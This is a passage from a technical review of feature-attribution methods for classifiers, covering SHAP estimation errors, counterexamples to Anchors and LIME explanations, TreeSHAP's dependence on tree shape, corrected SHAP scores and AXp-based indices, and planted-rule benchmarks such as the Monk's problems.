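| threeOf9 | 36 | 512 | 63 | 452 | 510 | 512 |
| mofn_3_7_10 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 944 |
| parity5+5 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 301 | 855 | 1,016 |
| All | | 3,200 | 113 | 941 | 1,990 | 3,034 |

The tool got the whole order right for 113 instances (3.53 per cent), all of them in mux6 and threeOf9. More than 70 per cent of the instances have more than four wrong pairs. Huang and Marques-Silva report that close to 30 per cent have more than eight, based on a printed total of 2,254 in the "at most 8" column. However, their counts for the separate data sets add up to only 1,990, which would make the share 38 per cent.

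Getting the order completely right is hard, because ten features have 3.6 million possible orders and one swapped pair is enough to fail. A random order of ten features would get 22.5 of the 45 pairs wrong on average. On mofn_3_7_10, where the tool never found the right order, it got between 5 and 16 pairs wrong. Its rankings are therefore closer to the exact ones than random orders would be, but a user can't rely on them for the relative position of two particular features.

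### How much of the mismatch comes from ties

Some wrongly ordered pairs may not matter, because the exact scores are tied. In the four-feature tree whose irrelevant feature has the largest score, features 2, 3 and 4 all score exactly −23/192. An estimate with small random errors will nearly always give them three different scores. If the exact ranking also lists them in order without ties, the two rankings will agree on these three features only one time in six, however small the errors are.

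Huang and Marques-Silva do not explain how they counted ties, but their xd6 example gives a clue. At (0,0,0,1,0,1,0,0,0) they list the features by exact score as 7, 3, 2, 9, 8, 1, 4, 6, 5. Under the rule behind this data set, the first six are interchangeable at this instance, and so are features 4 and 6, which makes 16 of the 36 pairs ties. The trained tree probably departs slightly from the rule, because the rule would give 2,268 irrelevant features with a non-zero score and the paper reports 2,256. Some of the ties may therefore be tiny differences, but misordering features that differ so little is hardly a serious error.

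The effect should be large on mofn_3_7_10. Its class is 1 when at least three of seven particular features equal 1, and the other three features are noise. If a tree followed this rule exactly, any two of the seven features with the same value would have the same score, and the noise features would all score zero. On average, 13.5 of the 45 feature pairs would be tied, and breaking the ties at random would produce six or seven wrong pairs per instance. The tool got nine or more pairs wrong on 824 of the 1,024 instances, so ties and near-ties could account for much of the mismatch on this data set, but probably not all of it.

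Sampling probably causes the rest. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) notes that the Python package averages over at most 100 rows of background data. With 100 random rows, an estimate of an average output of 1/2 is typically off by about 0.05. The scores at an instance add up to at most 1 in absolute value, so with ten features many of them will differ by less than 0.05. A more informative test would count only pairs whose exact scores differ by at least a stated margin, and would report how far off the scores are as well as whether they are in the right order.

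### Searching for counterexamples to an explanation

An explanation that names a set of features can be tested for sufficiency. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) does this for boosted trees, which are collections of small trees whose outputs add up to a score for each class. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

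They illustrate the problem with a model that sorts animals into seven classes, using one single-question tree per class. The values below are rounded from the version in Ignatiev (2020), *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.055 | 0.008 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.285 | −0.055 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.184 | −0.055 |
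| Fish | Fins? | 0.195 | −0.055 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.055 | 0.109 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.311 | −0.054 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.029 | −0.044 |

A pit viper has a tail, a backbone and venom, and the answer to the other four questions is no. "Reptile" has the highest score, 0.029, so the model classifies it as a reptile. Anchors explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, therefore reptile". A toad also fits the rule, but it has no tail and no venom, so "amphibian" has the highest score, 0.008. The toad is in the original data, so this counterexample is not an impossible animal.

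The model uses only seven yes/no features, so one can work out everything about this prediction by hand. The CXps are feathers, six legs, fins, backbone and milk, each of which changes the class when changed alone, and the pair of tail and venom, which changes it when both are changed. An AXp must therefore fix the first five features and either tail or venom. Ignatiev and colleagues give the AXp with tail.

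The model never asks about hair or teeth, so the rule from Anchors fixes only two of the seven answers. The rule leaves much open, since only three of the 32 ways to answer the other five questions lead to "reptile". We can infer little about the zoo from this proportion, because many of the 32 describe animals that don't exist, such as one with feathers and six legs.

For larger models, the researchers used Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic. For each path in each tree, they wrote a constraint that if an input meets the path's conditions, the tree contributes the value at the leaf. Further constraints add up the contributions for each class. They then fixed the features in the explanation and used Z3 to search for a counterexample, an input on which another class wins. If Z3 proves that none exists, the set of fixed features is sufficient, and the program tries to drop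 features from it.

The researchers used XGBoost to train models with 50 trees per class, each with up to three levels of tests. Three of the five data sets came from Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments comparing Anchors with LIME. The 2019 paper covers LIME and Anchors, and Ignatiev's 2020 overview adds SHAP. The middle columns give the share of explanations with a counterexample.

| Data set | Instances | LIME | Anchors | SHAP | Features in the anchor (average) | Features in the AXp found (average) |
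|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism (reoffending) | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german (credit risk) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The last two columns explain most of the variation for Anchors. On the lending data, one or two features usually guarantee the prediction, and Anchors finds them. On the german data, every sufficient set has at least three features, and the smallest sufficient sets have 6.3 on average, so a two-condition rule cannot pass.

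LIME and SHAP give scores, not sets of features, so the test needs a rule for converting scores into sets. For LIME, the researchers computed an AXp first and asked LIME for the same number of features. This helps LIME because at least one set of that size is certain to be sufficient, but it can also rule out larger sufficient sets. For example, the orchid tree had two AXps, {1,4} and {2,3,4}. If the program had found {1,4}, LIME would have been limited to two features and could have passed only by choosing that pair.

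On the compas data, 20.6 per cent of LIME's sets were sufficient but contained a feature that could be dropped. Each set was as large as the AXp the solver had found, so these sets must have contained a sufficient set smaller than that AXp. The solver's AXps had no superfluous features, but they were not always the shortest possible.

Neither LIME nor SHAP defines its scores as a guarantee, so for these methods the audits mostly concern which quantity they compute. Still, a user who takes "these four features explain the decision" to mean "these four features determine it" will be wrong most of the time on four of the five data sets.

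Ignatiev also acknowledges that the negative results assume an explanation should hold over the entire feature space. Constraints that exclude impossible inputs could remove some of the counterexamples.

### Why one counterexample does not refute an anchor

An anchor only has to hold for most of the inputs it covers. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early account of the method, defines a rule's precision as the share for which it holds, under a chosen distribution of inputs. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster version, states the promise as

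$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{Precision}(r) \geq \tau\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is usually 0.95, and $\delta$ is the small probability that the program accepts a rule below the threshold because of an unlucky sample.

Suppose a rule leaves ten yes/no features free and all 1,024 combinations of their values are equally likely. The rule can fail on 51 of them and still have a precision above 0.95. If it fails on one, its precision is 99.9 per cent, but the solver still classifies it as incorrect. The 99.4 per cent of recidivism rules with a counterexample could therefore, in principle, all have a precision above 0.95. To find out, one has to measure how often the rules hold.

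### Counting how often an anchor holds

*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) measured this for binarized neural networks, where all weights and the signals between blocks of layers are −1 or 1. Such a network can be written as a formula for a SAT solver. The networks had only about 25 neurons per layer, but their formulas needed up to 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses.

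The researchers combined the formula for the network with the conditions in the anchor and a description of the valid inputs. The precision of an anchor for class c is then

$$\frac{\text{number of valid inputs that satisfy the rule and get class } c}{\text{number of valid inputs that satisfy the rule}}.$$

Exact counting was too slow, so they used ApproxMC3, an approximate counter. It adds random constraints, each of which cuts the number of solutions roughly in half. When few enough solutions remain, it counts them and multiplies the count by 2 for each constraint it added.

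They tested anchors for 300 random inputs from each of three data sets, with the threshold at 0.95. They also repeated the count on inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features not fixed by the rule. Ignatiev gives the averages:

| Data set | Precision estimated by Anchors | Precision counted over all inputs | Precision counted near the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
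| lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

All the counted averages are below 0.95. The average rule fails on 8 to 33 per cent of the inputs it covers, which is stronger evidence against the anchors than a single counterexample. Restricting the count to nearby inputs helps, but "nearby" is a loose term here because, with yes/no features, at least half of all the inputs that satisfy the rule would qualify.

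The gap does not prove that Anchors miscalculated, because the count gives equal weight to every valid input and Anchors samples from its own distribution. In the running example, the rule "if $x_2 = 0$, then 0" holds for three of the four inputs it covers. If $x_1$ equals 1 in nine inputs out of ten, while $x_3$ remains even and the features are independent, the precision of the same rule is

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95.$$

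An estimated precision of 0.95 and a counted precision of 0.75 can both be correct for the same rule if they use different input distributions. Testing the sampling itself requires counting under the distribution that Anchors uses. A stated precision of 0.99 means little unless the user also knows which inputs it refers to.

With the settings used, the counter is guaranteed only to come within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80 per cent of the time. That guarantee is too weak on its own to distinguish 0.67 from 0.99, so the researchers rely on studies in which the typical error was about 4 per cent. A repeat of the audit could use a newer counter from *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), which handles these networks directly and issues a certificate that a separate program can check.

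Xing and Lagniez (2026) report more recent figures. Their own method, *MiSS*, competes with Anchors and also looks for sets with high precision. They measured precision with random perturbations and did not search for counterexamples. For logistic regression, a simple formula-based classifier, Anchors had a precision of 98.1 per cent on a banking data set with 16 features and 85.9 per cent on a breast data set with 30. When they adapted Anchors to neural networks that recognise three-dimensional shapes, its precision ranged from 58.6 to 95.8 per cent, depending on the network and the data. The lowest figures come from a task Anchors was not designed for, but the 85.9 per cent comes from ordinary tabular data.

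### Two trees, one function and two rankings

TreeSHAP is a fast algorithm in the SHAP tool for models built from decision trees. Its two main versions differ in how they handle features that are not fixed to the instance's values. The interventional version takes values for these features from rows of background data and averages the model's outputs. The path-dependent version needs no background data because it uses the training row counts stored in the tree. When the tree tests a fixed feature, this version takes the branch that matches the instance's value. It follows both branches for any other feature and weights their results by the share of training rows that went each way.

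Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that path-dependent TreeSHAP can rank features differently for two trees that compute the same function. Their example uses two numerical features, but the effect also occurs with two yes/no features.

Take the function that outputs 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal 1. Suppose the training data have ten rows: four are (1,1), four are (0,0), one is (1,0) and one is (0,1). The function treats the two features alike and so do the data, so a training program has no reason to prefer either of these trees:

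```
Tree A                                Tree B
x1 = 1? (10 rows)                     x2 = 1? (10 rows)
├── yes: x2 = 1? (5 rows)             ├── yes: x1 = 1? (5 rows)
│        ├── yes: output 1 (4 rows)   │        ├── yes: output 1 (4 rows)
│        └── no:  output 0 (1 row)    │        └── no:  output 0 (1 row)
└── no:  output 0 (5 rows)            └── no:  output 0 (5 rows)
```

The instance is (1,1), with output 1. In tree A, if only $x_1$ is fixed, the path-dependent version follows the "yes" branch at the root. Four of the five rows there have $x_2 = 1$, so the expected output is 0.8. If only $x_2$ is fixed, the version takes both branches at the root with weight 1/2 each. The "no" branch gives 0 and the "yes" branch leads to output 1, so the expected output is 0.5. With nothing fixed it is 0.4, and with both features fixed it is 1. The scores follow from Shapley's formula:

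$$\mathrm{Sv}(1) = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0.4) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 0.45, \qquad \mathrm{Sv}(2) = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0.4) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.15.$$

| Calculation | Only $x_1$ fixed | Only $x_2$ fixed | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
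| Average over matching rows, either tree | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In tree A, $x_1$ is three times as important as $x_2$, and in tree B the reverse is true. The interventional version gives both features the same score, as it should, because the function and the data are symmetric in the two features. The exact SHAP scores in the last row are also equal if one weights the inputs by their frequency in the training data.

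The path-dependent version goes wrong because it mixes the two ways of averaging. Tree A tests $x_2$ after $x_1$, so the stored counts for $x_2$ include only rows with $x_1 = 1$. The counts at the root include all rows, whatever their value of $x_2$. Fixing $x_1$ therefore changes the distribution the algorithm uses for $x_2$, but fixing $x_2$ doesn't change the one it uses for $x_1$. Ten million rows in the same proportions would give the same scores. In this example the discrepancy disappears only if the two features are independent in the training data.

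In Filom and colleagues' example, the two trees also separate the training data almost equally well, and the rankings disagree on every input in one region. The researchers worked at a US financial company, and US lenders are legally required to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. With path-dependent TreeSHAP, the factor listed first could depend on which of two equivalent trees the training program happened to build.

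*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* measured the size of this problem in simulations and on real data. In simulations with two features, the error of path-dependent TreeSHAP did not shrink as the data grew, whereas the error of a method that averages over background rows did. The paper also compared the importance that each approach gave to features and combinations of features in XGBoost models for 96 real data sets. On 33 of them, a related path-dependent algorithm was off by more than 30 per cent for at least one of the most important features or combinations. The defect therefore also affects models far larger than two-test trees.

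The interventional version does not depend on the tree's shape, but it needs enough background rows. Filom and colleagues note that the variance of its error is inversely proportional to the number of rows, while its running time is directly proportional. In the comparison on 96 data sets, averaging over 50 rows produced differences of more than 30 per cent on 18 data sets, and averaging over 100 rows did so on nine. When using all the data is impractical, *Fast Estimation* suggests running the calculation with 100 rows, then with 200, and checking whether the results change.

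## Importance scores rebuilt from sufficient sets of features

Even a SHAP tool that made no errors would give irrelevant features non-zero scores, because the exact scores do. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, blame the use of the average output, not Shapley's formula. They keep the formula and change what a set of features is worth:

$$\phi(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

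They call the results corrected SHAP scores.

### Crediting the feature that completes a sufficient set

With this definition of worth, a feature earns credit only when it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Shapley's weights are the probabilities of a random order. The corrected score is therefore the probability that a given feature is the one that first guarantees the prediction when someone fixes the features one at a time in random order. The running example has three features and so six orders:

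| Order of fixing | Completes the guarantee at (1,0,1) | Completes the guarantee at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 |

At (1,0,1), the rebuilt scores for features 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the irrelevant feature 3 scores 0 instead of its exact SHAP score of 1/8. At (1,1,1), the rebuilt scores are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so the relevant feature 1 scores 1/6 instead of 0.

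Létoffé and colleagues require a feature's score to be zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. They also require that renumbering the classes leave the scores unchanged, and that the definition work for classes that are names rather than numbers. The corrected score meets the last two conditions because sufficiency depends only on whether inputs get the same class as the instance.

The first condition holds because adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Every change in worth is therefore 0 or 1, so the changes cannot cancel. This means a feature's score is zero exactly when adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. By the relevance test for lookup tables, the features with a score of zero are exactly the irrelevant ones.

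Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the scores stay the same if a set is instead given the value 1 when changing its features can change the prediction. This is because each order can be read backwards. If we start with every feature fixed and release them one by one from last to first, the feature whose release first makes another class possible is the same one that completed the guarantee when we fixed them from first to last.

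A more modest repair scores a set of features by the share of inputs matching the instance on those features that also get its class. Létoffé and colleagues added this to the SHAP tool and tested it on six small trees from the earlier counterexamples, all with outputs other than 0 and 1. Across 112 instances, the ordinary tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified tool never did. The change does not help with yes/no outputs, such as those of the four-feature tree, because there it can only reverse the signs of the scores.

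For d-DNNF circuits, exact SHAP scores take polynomial time to compute, but computing the fully corrected scores is NP-hard, because checking which scores are zero would decide which features are relevant. The corrected scores remain easy to compute for lookup tables. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues treat exact computation for other models as an open problem.

### Counting AXps instead

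Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) had already proposed a simpler score in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*. A feature's score, called its formal feature attribution, is the share of the instance's AXps that contain it. In one example, a model of three small trees predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. For one person the AXps are {education, hours worked} and {education, marital status}, so education scores 1 and the other two features score 1/2. LIME and SHAP both gave weight to the person's family relationship, which is irrelevant, and neither ranked education first.

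Yu and colleagues object to their own definition because a feature in many two-feature AXps should count for more than one in the same number of ten-feature AXps. Their weighted version gives each AXp a total weight of one, divided equally among its features.

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at the same two scores, apart from a scaling factor, in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*. They took them from the study of voting power, which measures how much each member of an assembly matters to the outcome. Here the features are the voters and a sufficient set is a winning coalition. The plain count is called the Holler-Packel index, and the weighted one is called the Deegan-Packel index. Biradar and colleagues add a Responsibility index, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest AXp that contains the feature.

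Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, identify the corrected score as the Shapley-Shubik index, a member of the same family. They also consider the Banzhaf index, the share of all sets of other features that become sufficient when the feature is added.

At (1,0,1), all these scores give features 1 and 2 the same value and feature 3 zero. A rule with five yes/no features separates the scores. It outputs 1 when $x_1 = 1$, or when $x_2 = 1$ and at least one of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ equals 1. If all five features equal 1, the AXps are {1}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {2,5}.

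| Score | Running example at (1,1,1): features 1, 2, 3 | Five-feature rule: feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 3, 4, 5 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AXps | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weighted share | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Responsibility | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 3/4, 1/4 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.063 |
| Corrected SHAP | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
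| Exact SHAP | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.009 |

In the five-feature rule, $x_1 = 1$ guarantees the output by itself, and the output cannot change unless $x_1$ changes. Both counts still rank feature 2 first, because it has three partners and so appears in three AXps. Weighting by size reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The exact SHAP score, despite its faults, ranks the features correctly here. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) recommends the plain share as an "unbiased" measure of influence, which is hard to reconcile with this example.

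Responsibility has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on the size of the smallest AXp containing a feature. At (1,1,1) it gives the same score to feature 2, which can change the output on its own, as to features 1 and 3, which cannot. In a more extreme case from Létoffé and colleagues, feature 2 appears in ten AXps of three features each, and feature 1 appears in a single AXp of two features. Responsibility ranks feature 1 higher, whereas the corrected scores are 0.36 for feature 2 and 0.19 for feature 1.

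A feature's count also depends on whether one counts AXps or CXps. Létoffé and colleagues use the rule "$x_1$ and ($x_2$ or ($x_3$ and $x_4$))", again with all features equal to 1. The AXps are {1,2} and {1,3,4}, and the CXps are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}. Feature 1 therefore ranks above feature 2 by number of AXps (two to one) but below it by number of CXps (one to two). The corrected scores for features 1 to 4 are 7/12, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12, whichever kind of explanation is used.

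The corrected score is not the only reasonable choice. Biradar and colleagues want a feature's score to depend only on the AXps that contain it, so the score stays the same if those AXps do and never falls if the feature gains more. In the running example, feature 1's only AXp is {1,2} at both instances, yet its corrected score drops from 1/2 to 1/6. They prove that no score computed from AXps can meet this condition while also treating features alike however they are numbered, giving irrelevant features zero and always summing to 1 across features.

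The running example shows why. At (1,0,1), features 1 and 2 must score 1/2 each. At (1,1,1), feature 1 must keep its 1/2, feature 3 must get 1/2 by the same reasoning, and feature 2 must get at least 1/2, so the total is already at least 3/2. Giving up the condition on AXps seems the smaller loss, because the prediction at (1,1,1) has a second guarantee that doesn't involve feature 1, so it makes sense for feature 1 to score lower there.

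Many trees also have far too many AXps to list, so Yu and colleagues stop early and compute the shares from the AXps found so far. They have the solver search for CXps and collect AXps as a by-product, because a search for AXps tends to produce many CXps first. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) continues this work.

### What passing the relevance test proves

Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading only when it disagrees with relevance, so a score built from sufficient sets cannot be misleading in their sense. This guarantee is useful to someone who wants to know which features are relevant, but it is not evidence that relevance is the right standard. Someone who prefers scores based on the average output could equally define "misleading" so that it applies to every score except the exact SHAP score.

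The repair also loses information, because corrected scores are never negative and so cannot show that a feature counts against the prediction. For the meningitis patient without petechiae, the negative score for petechiae becomes 0.

The scores also ignore the size of an effect. If a model predicts house prices, the user has to choose how large a change in price counts as a different prediction. A change just over that threshold then affects the scores as much as one a hundred times larger. Ignoring size is desirable when classes are only names, and Létoffé and colleagues require it, but for prices it loses important information.

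The corrected score also doesn't depend on how many inputs break a guarantee. Suppose a model with 20 yes/no features outputs $x_1$, except that it outputs 0 when $x_2 = 0$ and all the other features equal 1. At the instance where every feature equals 1, the only AXp is {1,2}, so features 1 and 2 both score 1/2. Without the exception, which affects one row out of 1,048,576, feature 1 would score 1 and feature 2 would score 0. The exception raises the exact SHAP score of feature 2 only from 0 to 0.05.

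The larger jump is defensible, because the exceptional input is next to the instance and changing $x_2$ does change the output there. But a user told that $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter equally will have a poor idea of how the model works.

Evidence that does not presuppose relevance requires cases where the right answer is known for some other reason. Biradar and colleagues ran one such test, using classifiers that other researchers had designed to fool LIME and SHAP. These classifiers decide by race when an input looks like a real defendant from the COMPAS data, and by two harmless decoy features when it looks artificial, as the altered copies made by LIME and SHAP often do. Race should therefore rank first for nearly every real defendant.

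In the attack on LIME, LIME never ranked race among the top three features, while the count of AXps ranked it first for 84.5 per cent of defendants. In the attack on SHAP, the SHAP tool ranked race first for 41.6 per cent and the count did so for 86.7 per cent. Responsibility ranked race first even more often, for 92.1 per cent in the attack on LIME and 94.6 per cent in the attack on SHAP, but partly because it produces ties. In the attack on LIME, it also ranked each decoy first for 60.1 per cent of defendants, so race must have shared first place with a decoy for more than half of them. Biradar and colleagues did not test the corrected score. The attacks also target a known weakness of the sampling tools, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary models.

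### nuSHAP against the SHAP tool

Marques-Silva and colleagues wrote nuSHAP, a program that estimates corrected scores by drawing random orders of the features and, in each order, crediting the feature that completes a set sufficient to guarantee the prediction. They set the number of orders so that an estimate should be within 0.0015 of the true value with at least 98.5 per cent probability.

The rows that the SHAP tool sampled were recorded and reused for nuSHAP to keep the comparison fair. The tests covered 50 instances from each of ten tabular data sets and 20 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The overview by Létoffé and colleagues reports the same results.

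They compared the two rankings by rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the list. If $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ features that both rankings have in common, their settings amount to

$$\mathrm{RBO} = \tfrac12 A_1 + \tfrac14 A_2 + \tfrac18 A_3 + \tfrac1{16} A_4 + \tfrac1{32} A_5.$$

The table ranks SHAP scores by absolute value because the corrected scores have no sign. The "by chance" column gives this formula's average value for two random rankings.

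| Data set | Model | Features | Mean overlap | By chance | SHAP (seconds) | nuSHAP (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect_4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
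| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The overlap cannot reach 1, though Marques-Silva and colleagues find it surprising that it never does. The five weights add up to 31/32, so two identical rankings score about 0.97. Iris has only four features, so its maximum is 15/16, or about 0.94. At least one iris flower and one mux6 instance reached the maximum, so the two tools agreed completely on the features compared for those instances.

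Both papers conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools. That fits the MNIST result, but not the iris tree, where the mean of 0.84 is close to the maximum. On all ten tabular data sets, the mean is above chance, often many times above it. The MNIST result may also understate how much the tools agree, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Two methods could pick out the same pen stroke without sharing any of their top five pixels.

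nuSHAP was faster on six of the eleven data sets, including all the slowest ones. It started from rows that the SHAP tool had already drawn, however, so its times may leave out part of the work.

Using sampled rows also weakens the guarantee about irrelevant features. nuSHAP treats a set as sufficient if no sampled row contradicts it. Missing rows can therefore make an irrelevant feature look relevant, as removing the row (0,1) did in the two-feature table. This hardly matters for corral and mux6, because their samples contained nearly all of the 64 possible inputs. The average dna sample had 2,757 rows for 180 features, so fixing a few features could easily rule out every sampled row of another class.

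nuSHAP and the SHAP tool estimate different quantities, so they would often disagree even if both were perfectly accurate. Marques-Silva and colleagues nevertheless treat each disagreement as an error by the SHAP tool and say that nuSHAP is "guaranteed" not to mislead. The overlap figures measure the combined effect of the choice of definition and the sampling, and cannot show which ranking describes the model better.

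## Models trained on data with a known rule

Researchers can judge between two rankings by fixing the right answer before any explanation method runs. They choose a rule, use it to label a set of examples, train a model on them, and check whether the explanations identify the features in the rule. The right answer then doesn't depend on AXps or Shapley values. The design's weakness is the training step, because a model can fit the data without learning the rule.

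### Three rules about robots

Three of the decision diagrams that Huang and Marques-Silva tested came from the Monk's problems. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991), in *The MONK's Problems*, describe an artificial world of robots with six discrete features. The head and the body are each round, square or octagonal. The robot smiles or does not, holds a sword, a balloon or a flag, has a red, yellow, green or blue jacket, and wears a tie or does not. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 432 possible robots. Each problem has its own rule for which robots belong to the class:

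1. The head and body have the same shape, or the jacket is red.
2. Exactly two of the six features have their first value (round head, round body, smiling, sword, red jacket, tie).
3. The jacket is green and the robot holds a sword, or the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal.

The problems were a contest for learning algorithms and had nothing to do with explanations. At a summer school in Belgium, advocates of 19 learning methods, many of them the inventors, trained their programs on 124, 169 and 122 robots respectively and tested them on all 432. About 5 per cent of the training labels in the third problem were deliberately wrong. Some of the results, in per cent of robots classified correctly:

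| Learning method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID3 (decision tree) | 98.6 | 67.9 | 94.4 |
| AQ17-DCI (if-then rules) | 100 | 100 | 94.2 |
| Backpropagation (neural network) | 100 | 100 | 93.1 |
| Backpropagation with weight decay | 100 | 100 | 97.2 |
| Cascade correlation (neural network) | 100 | 100 | 97.2 |

These old scores show when a planted rule can serve as the correct answer when testing explanations of a trained model. A network that classifies all 432 robots correctly computes the same function as the rule, so it has the same AXps. On the second problem, only 142 robots belong to the class, so a program that always answers "no" is right 67.1 per cent of the time, and the ID3 tree is only slightly more accurate. There is therefore no reason to expect a correct explanation of this tree to recover the rule.

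The third problem shows that a model can be highly accurate without learning the full rule. A model that learns only the second half of the rule misclassifies the 12 robots that have a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, so it scores 420 out of 432, or 97.2 per cent. Two of the networks got exactly this score, though they may not have made the same 12 mistakes. The predictions of a model with only this half of the rule never depend on what the robot holds, but a test based on the full rule would mark an explanation as wrong for leaving that out.

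The rule also has to be applied to each robot separately. The first rule mentions three features, but if a robot has a red jacket and its head and body differ in shape, the only AXp is the jacket. This is true of 72 robots, one in six. A test that required all three features for every robot would penalise correct explanations of these 72.

### A model that uses a copy

A model can even be right about every example that ever occurs and still not use the features in the rule. Take three yes/no features and the rule "output 1 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$". In the data, $x_3$ always equals $x_1$, as when a form records the same fact twice. Only the inputs 000, 010, 101 and 111 occur. Tree A tests $x_1$ and $x_2$, and tree B tests $x_3$ and $x_2$. Both classify all the data perfectly, and a training program has no reason to prefer one to the other. These are the correct explanations at (1,1,1):

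| Model and inputs considered | AXps | Exact SHAP scores of features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree A, all eight inputs | {1,2} | 3/8, 3/8, 0 |
| Tree B, all eight inputs | {2,3} | 0, 3/8, 3/8 |
| Either tree, the four inputs that occur | {1,2} and {2,3} | 1/6, 5/12, 1/6 |

If the program built tree B, a perfect explanation of it would name features 2 and 3, and a benchmark with features 1 and 2 as its answer would count feature 3 as an error. Excluding impossible inputs removes the difference between the trees, but it makes both sets of features correct, not just the planted one, and splits the credit for $x_1$ between the original and its copy.

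A model trained on data with a known rule may learn a different rule, and an explanation method that describes the model correctly can then be marked wrong. *OpenXAI* (2022), a software framework for comparing explanation methods, raises this problem with earlier synthetic data sets and gives an example in which the labels depend on features A and B but the model relies on C and D. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes a small neural network whose behaviour after training does not match the importance scores built into its data.

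OpenXAI's own synthetic data come in clusters, and all the instances in a cluster share one set of true features. These features can differ between clusters, but they still come from the data generator. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) criticize both OpenXAI and XAI-Bench, a 2021 collection of synthetic data sets by Liu and colleagues, for taking the truth from the data generator. They also object that such benchmarks define importance for the whole data set instead of for single predictions, which seems too harsh on OpenXAI, given its clusters.

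Generating the features independently ensures that none is a copy of another, and checking the model on every possible input shows whether it learned the whole rule. This check is quick with 432 inputs, but it is practical only for small discrete data sets, so a planted rule can be a fully reliable standard for judging explanations only on data sets of this kind. Independent features also make the test less realistic, because real data contain many features that are nearly copies of each other.

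### Taking the answer from the model

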